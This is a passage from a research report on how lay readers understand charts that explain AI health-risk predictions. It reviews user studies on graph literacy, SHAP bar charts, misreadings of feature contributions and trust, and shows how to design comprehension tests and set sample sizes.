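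Their strangest result is for graph literacy. People who scored higher on the short graph literacy test did slightly worse on the same four statements (correlation −0.20). The group's average on the test was 2.46 out of 4. Graph literacy had no significant link with the overall score.

This is probably weak evidence about charts of contributions, because the study combined four types of explanation and only one was a bar chart. Another was a sentence about the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and a third was the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

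Durand, Yen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph literacy matters*, surveyed 436 people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. About 42% had no education beyond high school, and 86% had no bachelor's degree. Each person answered nine questions about the risk of cancer returning, three each with a table, a bar chart and an icon array. Of the traits measured, only graph literacy was significantly linked to the total score.

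The average graph literacy in this group was 1.47, compared with 2.2 in Okan and colleagues' national American sample. People in online studies such as the one by Xuan and colleagues may therefore read charts much better than many patients do.

Durand and colleagues found no significant link between schooling and graph literacy, but the evidence is limited because only 35 people in the survey had not finished high school. People with some college education had about twice that group's odds of high graph literacy (95% interval 0.97 to 4.38). Schooling probably does matter, but a reader's qualifications alone are a poor guide to how well they will cope with a chart.

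Low graph literacy is also common. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found it in about a third of people in both the United States and Germany. Okan and colleagues reanalysed data from 987 people in those two countries and found that those with high graph literacy gained more from having a chart alongside the numbers.

Okan and colleagues also report that people with low graph literacy pay less attention to titles, axis labels and scales, and rely more on obvious features such as the height of a bar. This strengthens the case for the diverging bar chart, where readers can see the direction of a contribution without using the legend, although none of these studies tested signed contributions.

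### Twelve app users and 546 graduates

Willson and colleagues noticed that, among the 12 people who tried their diabetes app, those with backgrounds in fields such as accounting and business consistently preferred the bar chart because it was clear and made precise comparison easy. The pie chart appealed to people who cared more about appearance, including people with less schooling and some from informatics and architecture.

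People with only elementary or middle schooling found both charts hard to understand at first. They got the main message from the colours, taking red to mean danger and green to mean good, but needed the text to understand it precisely. So the less educated users tended to prefer the pie chart, although some could not read it without help.

The pattern is plausible, since accountants work with bar charts and tables every day. But 12 people are too few to establish it, and Willson and colleagues do not report how many belonged to each group. If the 12 formed four groups of three and everyone chose between two charts by tossing a coin, all the members of at least one group would pick the same chart about two times in three. The researchers could also have grouped people by age, sex or many other traits, and one of these would probably have produced a pattern too.

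A proper test would need far more people. If 70% of one group and 50% of another preferred bars, it would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Collaris and colleagues found no such pattern in their much larger house-price experiments. They asked all 546 participants about their visual skills, cognitive skills and knowledge of AI, expecting more expert readers to benefit from the waterfall and force plots. Visual skills and AI knowledge made no significant difference to which plot worked best. People with higher cognitive skills did somewhat better at adding contributions with the bar chart, but not with the waterfall plot.

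People who reported knowing more about AI found the plots more informative but gave slightly fewer right answers, by about a fifth of a question out of nine for each unit on the team's scale.

Collaris and colleagues go too far in concluding that their advice applies to all users, whatever their visual literacy, cognitive skill or experience with AI. Everyone in the experiments had at least a bachelor's degree, so the people who struggled most with the diabetes app could not have taken part. Participants also rated their own traits, so a high rating for visual skills may just reflect confidence.

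The two findings are compatible. Willson and colleagues found differences in chart preference among users ranging from middle-school leavers to professionals, and included a pie chart. Collaris and colleagues measured how often graduates answered correctly, and did not test a pie chart.

Ngai and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own study of a diabetes display. They recruited lab-mates, classmates and family members, most with a STEM background, and one participant still did not know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes. They warn that research on such displays may be skewed because researchers tend to recruit people like themselves.

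### One chart for everyone

Differences between readers are often larger than differences between charts. In the Medicaid survey, people averaged 1.91 right answers out of 3 with the table, 1.85 with the bar chart and 1.80 with the icon array. Only the gap between the table and the icon array was statistically significant. Total scores varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points out of a possible 9.

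*Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* describes an experiment with 407 people, split evenly between high and low numeracy and graph literacy. Those who saw an icon array and those who saw a bar graph did not differ significantly in how well they understood the risks of stroke and death.

Readers with different levels of numeracy may also prefer the same display. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women* asked 858 people about seven displays of risk. Most groups, whatever their numeracy, preferred the same icon array of 100 people, though some people with low numeracy scores preferred a version with 10.

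This evidence supports a single default chart, although it comes from charts of risks rather than contributions. It also suggests that weak readers would gain little from swapping one reasonable chart for another, and they might gain more from plain numbers. People in the Medicaid survey who saw the table first scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher in total than those who started with a bar chart or icon array, perhaps because the table made the later charts easier to follow. For A, this is another reason to print the points beside each bar, with the risk of 24% and the average of 10% in large type above them.

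### Letting readers choose

The diabetes app offers its two charts on the grounds that no single one suits everyone. Offering both helps understanding only if people choose the chart they read best.

Gaissmaier and colleagues tested this with 160 students in Spain, using information about the benefits and side effects of painkillers. Half the students chose between a graph and plain numbers after seeing a sample of each. The others received one of the two at random. Everyone answered questions with the information in front of them, and again from memory after a two-hour break.

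The format made a real difference to some students. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Reader | Numbers | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Lower graph literacy | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| Higher graph literacy | 70.3 | 77.4 |

Students with lower graph literacy did clearly better with numbers, while the others did better with graphs, but not significantly. Students could therefore have gained several points by choosing the format that suited them. However, those who picked the graph had almost the same graph literacy as those who picked the numbers (0.82 and 0.83 out of 1). Students with a choice scored 71.7 overall, compared with 70.8 for those without. The study could only reliably detect differences of about 6 points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

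People did find the display more attractive when they could choose it, rating it 3.70 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when they had no choice. Part of the difference may come from the usual tendency to like something more after choosing it, but the result fits Gaissmaier and colleagues' conclusion that people choose largely by looks.

The participants were students with above-average graph literacy, and their answers had no consequences. Patients reading real results might choose more carefully, but the 12 app users give little reason to expect this, since some who favoured the pie chart needed the text to understand it.

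A choice of formats is harmless if every format contains the information the reader needs. The app's pie chart does not, because it looks the same for a risk of 24% and a risk of 11.4%. A choice between the diverging bar chart and a plain list of the same contributions in points would be better for A, because readers who dislike charts would still get the same information.

### A short lesson in reading the chart

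Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining with Examples*, tested short spoken introductions to four unusual charts, such as a chord diagram, which shows connections between items around a circle. Among 680 people, each extra point on a 30-point scale of self-rated chart skill was associated with about 0.08 more correct answers out of eight.

All the recorded introductions explained what the parts of the chart meant. Some also gave examples of facts the chart showed, none of which answered a test question. People who heard only the explanation averaged 5.09 right answers out of eight. Those who also heard examples averaged 5.75 if the examples came at the end and 5.63 if they were mixed in with the explanation. That gain is as large as the difference in score associated with seven or eight points of self-rated skill. The examples made the recordings about 50 seconds longer. An opening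 sentence stating the chart's topic made no significant difference.

Everyone in this experiment heard some introduction, so it can't show how much an explanation helps compared with none. An explanation would probably help less with a bar chart, which most people already know. That familiarity is also a reason to choose bar charts, because skill with charts may then matter less.

Designers may need help writing the lesson. In an earlier part of the study, 110 people wrote introductions, and those who rated their chart skills higher tended to give more general rules and fewer examples. Yang and colleagues recommend getting feedback from people with different levels of skill.

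A lesson should also mention anything that looks familiar but works differently. Several people in that study read a waterfall chart of a company's income as an ordinary bar chart and took the top of each red bar as the total for that month. Someone who made a similar mistake with A's waterfall plot would see BMI's bar end at 12% and conclude that BMI added 12 points, when it added 6.

Ngai and colleagues suggest showing a sample chart and a detailed explanation of it with any uncommon chart. For a diverging bar chart, two sentences above the reader's own bars may be enough: "Bars to the right show what raised your risk, and bars to the left show what lowered it. For example, your family history raised it by 12 points and your age lowered it by 5." The sentences take about ten seconds to read, and a nurse or community health worker could say them aloud while pointing at the bars.

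Readers who already understand the chart can skip this written lesson and miss almost nothing, so an app can show it to everyone without testing them first. The lesson also suits a printed letter, where readers cannot choose between charts.

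## Preventing wrong conclusions about the risk and the model

Someone who can read A's diverging bar chart may still believe that 24% is the chance of having diabetes today, or that losing weight would lower that figure by 6 points. Teaching readers how the bars work prevents neither mistake, because both concern information the chart leaves out.

### What the 24% refers to

Ngai and colleagues gave 15 people a working display of type 2 diabetes risk and asked them to treat a sample patient's result as their own. A bar chart compared the patient's risk with the population average, and a waterfall chart explained the prediction. Participants could also adjust the patient's age, weight and smoking status and see how the risk changed.

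Several participants could not tell whether the percentage meant that the patient had diabetes now or might develop it later. One asked whether it covered the next ten years, a lifetime or some other period. Another said the accuracy figures meant little if you didn't know what the model was predicting. Most participants had a technical background, and their average age was 28, so a general audience would probably have at least as much trouble.

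The answer matters to A because a 24% chance of having diabetes today is a reason to arrange a blood test, while the same chance of developing it over 40 years leaves time to act.

The period a risk estimate covers depends on the records used to train the model, so designers can't choose it. If those records show only who had diabetes at the time, the model estimates the chance that someone has diabetes now, and adding "in the next ten years" would be false. Xuan and colleagues used records labelled by whether a patient has diabetes, but told participants that the model predicted a high or low risk of developing a disease. This is harmless in an experiment about explanations, but the same wording in an app would mislead users.

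If A's model was trained on data from people whom researchers followed for ten years, a suitable sentence would be: "Out of 100 people with answers like yours, we expect about 24 to develop type 2 diabetes in the next 10 years. This is not a diagnosis." This adds one line of text. It names the disease in full, which one participant needed, and gives the time period. The study did not compare different wordings, so this suggestion is based on the questions participants asked.

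### Comparing A with other people

A's risk is 14 points above the average of 10%. It is also correct to say that it is 2.4 times the average, or 140% higher, but these two figures leave out the starting point. If the average risk of a rare disease is 0.1% and someone's predicted risk is 0.24%, that is also 2.4 times the average, but it means only 1.4 extra cases per 1,000 people, compared with 140 per 1,000 at A's risk.

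Relative figures can also persuade people without informing them better. Ngai and colleagues summarise a review that found people agreed to a treatment more readily when they read about risk in relative terms. The review covered treatment decisions, not risk scores, but A would probably be more alarmed by "140% higher" than by "24%, compared with an average of 10%". Displays should give the absolute figures first, and most need no other figures.

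In one study that Ngai and colleagues cite, showing people how their risk compared with the average did not change how they judged their risk, how they felt about it, or which treatment they intended to choose. That is reassuring for designers who worry that the comparison will frighten people, but it also suggests that the comparison may have little effect. Ngai and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study in which people looked at their risk figures and remembered some of them, but still judged their risk mainly by what they already believed and tended to underestimate it.

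The average is easy to misread because most people may be below it. If a few people have a risk of 50% and most have a risk of about 5%, the average could be 10%. Person C, with a risk of 7.2%, would then be below average but at higher risk than most people. A chart of how many people fall into each band of risk, like the one in the diabetes study's display, can show where most people are, but it is one more chart to read.

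One participant wanted a comparison with people of a similar background, and Ngai and colleagues recommend it. But adding one to a display like A's would put two averages on the screen, one for comparison and one as the baseline of the bars. The two would probably differ. Age takes 5 points off A's risk, so A is probably younger than most people in the data, and the average for A's age group is probably below 10%. Recalculating the contributions with A's age group as the baseline would leave only one average, but the bar for age would almost disappear, and the other bars would probably change too.

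An icon array shows an absolute risk directly. For A, it would have 100 small figures with 24 of them coloured. A review summarised by Ngai and colleagues found that people generally understood tables and pictographs, such as icon arrays, better than other formats, though they preferred bar charts. Pictographs may particularly suit older people and those who find numbers difficult, but they can also make people overestimate a risk. The studies in the previous sections found little difference between icon arrays and bar charts, so an icon array is optional for A's 24%.

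Icon arrays are unsuitable for showing each factor's contribution to the prediction. Colouring 12 of the 24 figures for family history would suggest that family history made 12 people ill, which is the same error as with the pie chart.

### What readers infer from the bars

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people understand what an explanation shows and whether they draw conclusions it doesn't support. Their 200 participants each saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one. Participants could tell from the explanation whether one statement was "true" or "false", but it didn't give enough information to judge the other, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

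One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model as a whole. With this chart, 68% of people correctly judged the statement that the chart could confirm or refute, such as whether glucose was the most important factor. Another statement was that increasing two measurements, such as BMI and insulin, would raise the predicted risk. The chart could not confirm or refute this because its bars did not show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk. The paper's regression results imply that only about 20% of people recognised this.

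Guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the chart seems to have led people towards a wrong answer. This may be partly because people dislike answering "cannot infer". On average, they chose it for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was right for four. But when the explanation was instead a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction, 39% recognised what was missing.

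This chart described a whole model, whereas A's diverging bar chart describes one prediction. A's chart shows that BMI raised the risk, but not how a higher or lower BMI would change it.

Readers seem to assume that a feature's bar shows how the prediction would change if the feature changed. In the house-price study by Collaris and colleagues, 91% of participants expected the price to move in a particular direction if a feature increased. SHAP values can't show this, because they compare the house as it is with a baseline. LIME weights come closer, since they approximate how fast the prediction changes as a feature moves away from its present value, but readers can't tell from the bars which method produced them.

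The team suspects that many participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime means cheaper houses. That may be a good guess about houses, but the model's predictions might not follow it. The problem is probably worse with health predictions, because people already have firm ideas about weight, smoking and exercise.

Rago and colleagues asked more directly what readers thought the numbers were. After each patient, on a new page, participants chose the best description of a feature's percentage from four options:

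- the change in predicted risk if the feature moved to its baseline value, which is right for Occlusion-1
- a representative importance, based on different combinations of the other features, which is right for SHAP
- the share of the patient's risk that comes from the feature
- the average risk that the model gives patients with that value

The results are in odds, which convert to about 32% correct for the public with SHAP (95% interval about 19% to 43%) and 24% with Occlusion-1. Guessing would give 25%. Medical students were 24% correct with SHAP and 39% correct with Occlusion-1, the only result clearly above guessing.

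When asked to name the most important feature, 72% of the same members of the public were right for at least three of the four patients, even though they didn't know what its number measured. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard, and the right answer for SHAP is the least natural of the four answers.

### "If I lose weight, my risk falls by 6 points"

This is the conclusion A is most likely to draw from a BMI bar of +6. It is close to the definition of an Occlusion-1 percentage, which was a wrong answer for SHAP in the test above. The two-feature model from the start of the report gave one reason to doubt this conclusion. The table compares that model with a second invented one.

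| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with neither feature | 10% | 10% |
| Prediction with family history only | 18% | 25% |
| Prediction with BMI only | 12% | 19% |
| Prediction with both | 28% | 28% |
| SHAP contribution of family history | +12 | +12 |
| SHAP contribution of BMI | +6 | +6 |
| Fall in the prediction if only BMI returns to the baseline | 10 points | 3 points |

BMI's 6 points are the average of what it adds before and after family history is included. Those amounts are 2 and 10 points in Model 1, and 9 and 3 points in Model 2, so the two models produce identical charts for the same person. But a reader who expects the risk to fall by 6 points would see it fall by 10 in Model 1 and by 3 in Model 2. The fall is smaller in Model 2 because the contributions of family history and BMI overlap in that model.

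Both figures are based on BMI falling all the way to the baseline. Suppose A is 1.70 metres tall and has a BMI of 31, and the baseline is the average BMI of 26. A weighs 89.6 kg and would weigh 75.1 kg at the average BMI. Even if the bar did show the effect of that change, A would have to lose 14.5 kg to get that effect. A loss of 3 kg might not change the predicted risk, because models made of decision trees often give the same prediction for a range of values. One participant in the diabetes study noticed that several weights produced the same risk.

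A's blood pressure also adds 4 points to the prediction. Losing 14.5 kg might lower it, so the prediction could fall by more than the effect of BMI.

The chart explains A's prediction, but A cares about diabetes itself. The model is based on comparisons between people with different BMIs, not on following people as they lost weight. Some people are thin because they are ill, and the cancer tool QCancer includes unintentional weight loss as a warning sign. A chart of contributions therefore can't replace studies of people who lost weight, which a doctor would need to find out what losing weight would do for A.

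### From one prediction to the whole model

A reader may also think that a chart explaining one person's prediction shows how the model treats everyone. In Model 1, A's family history contributes 12 points. If A's brother had the same family history but a BMI at the baseline, his risk would be 18%, and family history would contribute only 8 points. A would be wrong to tell him that a family history "counts for 12 points" in the model, even though the chart correctly shows that it does for A.

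Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021) tested how well people can learn a model's general behaviour from explanations of single cases. They wanted to know whether readers fall for the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Cells were red if a fact raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, based on SHAP values, and pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect. Participants could also load other requests or invent their own. The model used only seven features. Forty people took part with a researcher present, and another 107, all with at least an undergraduate degree, took part online.

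The online group first saw the predictions without explanations and rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average. The explanations raised this to 4.75. Participants then described in writing how the model worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict for new cases. Finally, they saw how many they had got right.

By then, the average rating had fallen to 3.64, lower than before the explanations. Between the first and last ratings after the explanations, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group lowered their rating of their own understanding. On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought.

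Chromik and colleagues tested only people who had seen explanations, so the scores can't show how much the SHAP values helped. The participants were also trying to learn the whole model, which most patients have no reason to do. But the participants had at least 16 cases to compare and A has one, so a display for A should describe its bars as "your result" and avoid phrases such as "how the model works".

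### Why trust is a poor measure of a display

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the loan study with six displays, found that people who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less (r = −0.28), although designers often hope that explanations will increase trust.

They had good reason, because the model recommended a loan for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

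Kaufman and colleagues asked participants whether the model seemed fair and whether it used factors that might discriminate. They estimated how much of the link between comprehension and trust was explained by this perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. Apart from its link to perceived bias, comprehension had almost no effect on trust (+0.05, not statistically significant).

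The team tested this in three experiments. The pop-up showing the size and direction of each effect, which had greatly improved comprehension, also raised perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. When the team replaced the model with a fairer one, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations.

The third experiment changed only the display and kept the model equally biased. The model looked less biased in a version that showed extra graphs when people pointed at a feature than in a plainer version. With the extra graphs, trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher and comprehension was almost the same. A designer who chose the display that made people trust the model more would therefore choose the one that made its bias less apparent.

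People's own interests mattered more than any of these changes. Trust was about 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. People using health apps may similarly believe a low risk more readily than a high one, but this study can't show that.

Some participants in the diabetes interviews distrusted the display for a different reason. One lowered the patient's weight, saw the predicted risk rise, and said they would trust the display more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". Another became less confident after seeing that smoking made no difference. In such cases the model is sometimes wrong. Ngai and colleagues point out that a model can produce unrealistic trends, particularly for combinations of values that were rare in its data. At other times the pattern is real and the reader's expectation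 is wrong.

They recommend explaining surprising results on the screen, and participants also asked for explanations, including links to articles. The advice is sensible if somebody knows the explanation. But if a flaw in the model caused the result, a plausible explanation would lead readers to trust the model again when they shouldn't. Developers should first try each control across its whole range, ask a clinician about anything odd, and remove the control if nobody can explain its effect.

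### Effects on what people intend to do

Ngai and colleagues also asked whether the display would make people think about changing their habits. Participants mostly said it gave them too little information to act on. One pointed out that nobody can become younger and said advice on sugar or diet would have meant more. Another had learned that they should look into the subject further but had no clear idea what to change. The figures were a sample patient's, and the study didn't follow participants up, so it can't show whether a real result would have led them to change their habits.

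The reviewed research on other displays has mixed findings. Some studies suggest that interactive displays and stories can encourage people to change their behaviour, and one found that patients who saw images of their own cardiovascular system tended to reduce their risk. Another argues that the format of information alone has little effect. None of this work tested a chart of contributions, so there is no good evidence that seeing "BMI: +6 points" makes anyone lose weight.

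It might even discourage people. If A lost weight hoping for a 6-point fall and the app then showed a fall of 3 points, or no change, A could reasonably conclude that the effort had been pointless, even though it might have improved A's health.

### Stating what the chart does not show

Several displays in these studies had explanatory notes. Rago and colleagues printed the meaning of the percentages above every explanation, and Xuan and colleagues put a sentence beside their bar chart saying it showed how important each measurement was "overall". Most people still got the questions about meaning and missing information wrong. Neither study had a group without the notes, so they may have helped a little, but they were clearly not enough to prevent these mistakes.

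Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclaimers can solve the problem, because any explanation leaves out too many things to list and it is unclear whether readers can apply a warning. This is a reason to write one specific sentence about the most likely mistake and put it directly under the bar where readers would make it. For A, the sentence could be "This does not tell you how much your risk would change if you lost weight." Unlike the notes in those studies, it would address the exact conclusion a reader is about to draw. Nobody has tested such a sentence in this setting.

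### Pairing two explanations

A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), proposes using one explanation to fill the gap in another. In its example, cholesterol contributes most to a patient's risk of a heart attack, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A second, counterfactual explanation gives a small set of changes that would alter the prediction, such as lower blood pressure together with more exercise.

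The second explanation would mislead if it appeared alone, because readers might think blood pressure and exercise are the most important factors. Showing the contributions as well corrects that impression, because cholesterol ranks first among them. Under the paper's rule, paired explanations should share enough content for readers to connect them, and each should add something new. Pairing a chart of the factors that most affect the model's predictions overall with advice for one patient would break this rule, because readers can't easily relate the two.

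Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the pairs with users, and they recognise that two explanations might overload people. The earlier experiment also gives some reason for caution. Participants read, for example, that a patient would have been rated low risk with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29, and only 53% correctly judged a statement about such an explanation. One of the statements was that changing BMI alone would be enough for a low-risk rating. A patient who reads about two changes may make only the easier one and expect the full result.

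### What-if displays

A counterfactual can give a single target or a range. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared the two in a study of 252 lay people who read explanations of refused loans. Some explanations gave one value that would have led to approval, such as an income of $1,000, and others gave a range, such as $1,000 to $1,500. People who saw ranges answered more questions correctly and felt that they understood more. Whether the explanation used numbers, sentences or a picture affected how long people took, but not how well they understood it.

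Ranges probably help because few people hit a target exactly. An applicant whose income is $1,200 can see that it falls within a range, but has to guess what a single target of $1,000 means for them. VanNostrand and colleagues note that some methods for producing ranges don't guarantee approval for every value inside them, so designers should check for that guarantee before printing a range.

Loan applicants have an obvious goal, approval, but there is no obvious target for A's risk, so an app would have to choose one, such as an estimate below 15%, and explain why. It could then rerun the model and report: "For someone like you with a BMI between 24 and 27 and normal blood pressure, the estimate is between 13% and 15%." (These figures are invented.) Unlike the BMI bar, this shows how the estimate would differ with other values, and it changes BMI and blood pressure together because they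 are linked.

The controls in the diabetes study changed one value at a time. When participants lowered the patient's weight, cholesterol stayed the same, although in a real patient it might well have fallen too. This could create a patient unlike anyone in the data, for whom the model's prediction is unreliable. Ngai and colleagues suggest linking such features, or letting people change a habit, such as diet or exercise, and showing how the measurements and then the risk would change.

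That second idea requires much more than a risk model. It also requires estimates of how changing diet affects weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, drawn from studies of people who changed their diet. Without those estimates, an app can still show what the model predicts for other values, as long as the label reads "estimate for a person with these values" rather than "your risk if you lose weight".

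## Testing whether readers understood

Several of the suggestions for person A's display, such as the warning under the BMI bar, are untested, so a designer who adopts them will want to check whether they work. Asking readers whether the display was clear is the quickest check and worth doing, but their answers are a poor guide to whether they read it correctly.

### Feeling informed and being right

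In the loan study with six displays, participants rated how well they understood the model's decisions, how easy its output was to understand and how likely they were to use the display to explain a model to someone else. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports a correlation of 0.33 between these ratings and the same people's scores on factual questions. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of any two participants, the one who gave higher ratings would also have the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

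Average ratings can also be misleading when comparing two charts, even though one person's overconfidence might cancel out another's modesty. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) found such a case in *Perceived System Predictability*. They showed 200 people a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Participants studied 20 of its decisions, predicted its decisions on new reviews, and then rated how predictable it was using six statements, such as "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." Some saw a heat map that shaded the important words, some saw the same values as bars, and others saw no explanation.

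People with heat maps rated the program as significantly more predictable than people with bars did, but the format made no significant difference to how many decisions they predicted correctly. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between these ratings and correct predictions was practically zero (0.05). The relationship was stronger in a second analysis that accounted for trust, time spent and other factors, so the ratings were somewhat informative. Each version had only 25 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference in correct predictions.

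Schuff and colleagues suspect that heat maps give people a stronger sense of gaining information, but they can't tell whether the heat maps raised the predictability ratings or the bars lowered them. Trust ratings were lower with heat maps than with bars, so a designer choosing by ratings would pick heat maps if readers rated predictability and bars if they rated trust.

In some versions, the team added random noise to the word scores, which made the program partly unpredictable. People's predictions got worse, but their ratings did not fall. The team thinks people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive. An earlier experiment used a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes, so nobody had such a sense, and ratings did follow how predictable the program was. Health risks are more like the reviews, because most people already have opinions about weight and smoking.

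Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of an explanation's method and form. He recruited 280 people online and showed them predictions about either obesity or whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanation gave each feature's contribution, a rule, or the changes that would alter the prediction, as either bars or a written list. Control groups saw the prediction alone. Participants then picked the features they thought the model had used, and Delaunay checked their choices against the explanation.

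The explanation method had a large effect on precision, the share of a person's choices that were right. In the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with contributions, compared with about 0.3 with no explanation. Precision did not differ significantly between bars and text, but people who saw bars in the obesity task became more confident in their own predictions than people who read text.

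That effect on confidence did not appear in the reoffending task, so it needs to be replicated. Form also made some difference to understanding, because people who read contributions or rules as text found more of the important features in the obesity task than people who saw them as bars. With 60 people per form in each task, Delaunay could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

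He also found no correlation between how well people thought they understood and how well they chose. In the obesity task, even control participants, who received no explanation, rated their understanding at around 4 out of 5. When he asked them what was good and bad about the explanation, some did not seem to notice that it was missing.

### Errors in both directions

How much people overrate their understanding varies with the question and the reader, so a designer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

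Xuan and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after every answer. When the explanation contained the answer, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When the answer was missing, people who read one into the bar chart were significantly more confident than those who noticed this. Participants also rated the bar chart easier to understand than the counterfactual sentence, although they over-interpreted the bar chart more often. Ratings of ease alone would therefore have favoured the display that misled more people.

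Ngai and colleagues found the opposite error in their diabetes interviews. Of the nine people with complete scores, six understood the display better than they thought, and eight did so for the part with adjustable inputs. One participant was far too confident in both parts.

This result depends on comparing participants' ratings with the researchers' scoring of their spoken answers. The same people would look modest under more generous scoring and overconfident under stricter scoring. Patients may also be less modest than these mostly technical participants.

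Clarity ratings are still useful because a display that feels difficult may go unread. One person interviewed by Ngai and colleagues said that people won't try to learn from something that isn't easy to understand. A test can include a clarity rating, preferably before the factual questions, because the loan-default participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues lowered their ratings after they had to show what they knew.

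### Five questions about person A

The questions in the table cover what a reader should be able to say about A's result. Each question also has "cannot tell from this chart" as a possible answer. The chart being tested prints A's risk, the average risk and the points for each feature.

| What it tests | Question | Other choices | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | What is A's estimated risk of diabetes? | 10%, 12%, 30% | 24% |
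| Order | Which fact had the second-largest effect on A's risk, whether up or down? | Age, blood pressure, exercise | BMI |
| Direction | How did A's age affect the estimated risk? | Raised it, made no difference | Lowered it |
| Size | How many points did family history and BMI add together? | 6, 12, 24 | 18 |
| Limits | If A's BMI fell to the average, how far would the estimated risk fall? | Not at all, 3 points, 6 points, 12 points | Cannot tell from this chart |

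Each wrong answer should correspond to a specific mistake. On the first question, people who answer 10% have mistaken the average for A's risk, those who answer 12% have mistaken family history's contribution for it, and those who answer 30% have mistaken the total influence for it. On the last question, 6 points is the length of the BMI bar, so if many people choose it, the warning under the bar isn't working.

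A good question also can't be answered without the chart. Many people expect age to raise the risk of diabetes, so a reader who ignores the chart will probably get the direction question wrong. Person C is a better test, because family history lowers C's risk. It also helps if the right answer doesn't appear elsewhere on the screen. For example, BMI and blood pressure together add 10 points, but a reader could choose 10 just because the average risk is 10%.

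The option "Cannot tell" has to appear under every question, or it will give away the answer. People tend to avoid it, as the participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues did. Someone who never chooses it can still get four of the five questions right, so the designer should report results on the limits question separately from the total score.

Before the main test, a few readers should explain each question in their own words. Schuff and colleagues did this with 25 people for their rating statements and found that some who described a neutral opinion had chosen 5 on a seven-point scale, so the team labelled every point. Without this check, readers may misread a question, as in the house-price study, where many participants overlooked the word "minimal" and answered incorrectly. Ngai and colleagues' open question, which asks what the chart is trying to show "in plain language", also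 works well at this stage. The misunderstandings that come up make good wrong answer options for the final test.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A designer comparing a pie chart, a one-sided bar chart and a diverging bar chart should have a computer assign each person to a chart at random. If readers chose for themselves, the people who picked bars might already be better at reading charts, and their skill would make the bar charts look easier to understand than they are.

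Everything except the chart should stay the same, including the contributions, their order, the colours, the display size and the surrounding sentences. In the loan study, Kaufman's team standardised terms such as "base value" and "bias value" across the six displays. For A, this means printing the points on both the pie and the bars. If the pie shows "20%" for BMI and the bars show "+6 points", the test compares units as well as shapes, and nobody can answer the size question from the pie.

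A designer may still want to compare the pie chart, exactly as the diabetes app shows it, with another finished chart. That is a fair test of the two products, but it can't show whether the shape or the percentages caused any difference.

A fourth group could see only A's risk and the average. Their scores would show how many questions people can answer by guessing or from general knowledge, as the scores of Delaunay's control groups did. If people who see a chart score barely higher than this group on direction, they have learned little about direction from it, however it compares with the other charts.

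Participants should be the people who will use the display. Kölmel (2026) repeats a warning by Miller and colleagues that data scientists often develop explanations for other data scientists. Data scientists are the easiest people for a research team to recruit. Online studies can also miss people with little schooling. Delaunay, for example, admitted only people with at least a high school diploma.

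Quality checks can remove weaker readers too. After his introduction, Delaunay asked the obesity group how BMI is calculated and the other group why someone would calculate the risk of reoffending. There were 10 wrong answers to the first question and 30 to the second, and he recruited more people until every group had 20 who had answered correctly. This makes sense in an experiment on explanations in general, but in a test of a patient letter it would exclude the patients most likely to misread the letter. A safer check requires attention but no understanding, such as "please choose the third answer".

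To reach people with little schooling, a designer will probably have to go to clinics or community centres and offer a paper version or someone to read the questions aloud. Fifty such readers per chart would be enough to reveal a serious problem, but not a small difference between charts. If 65% of them answered correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 78%.

### How many people to recruit

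The number depends on the smallest difference that would change the designer's decision. Suppose 75% of readers get the direction question right with one chart and 65% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed per chart is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 325

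The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 0.75 and 0.65. Comparing two charts therefore takes about 650 people, and comparing three takes about 975. A study with only 100 people per chart would miss the difference about two times in three.

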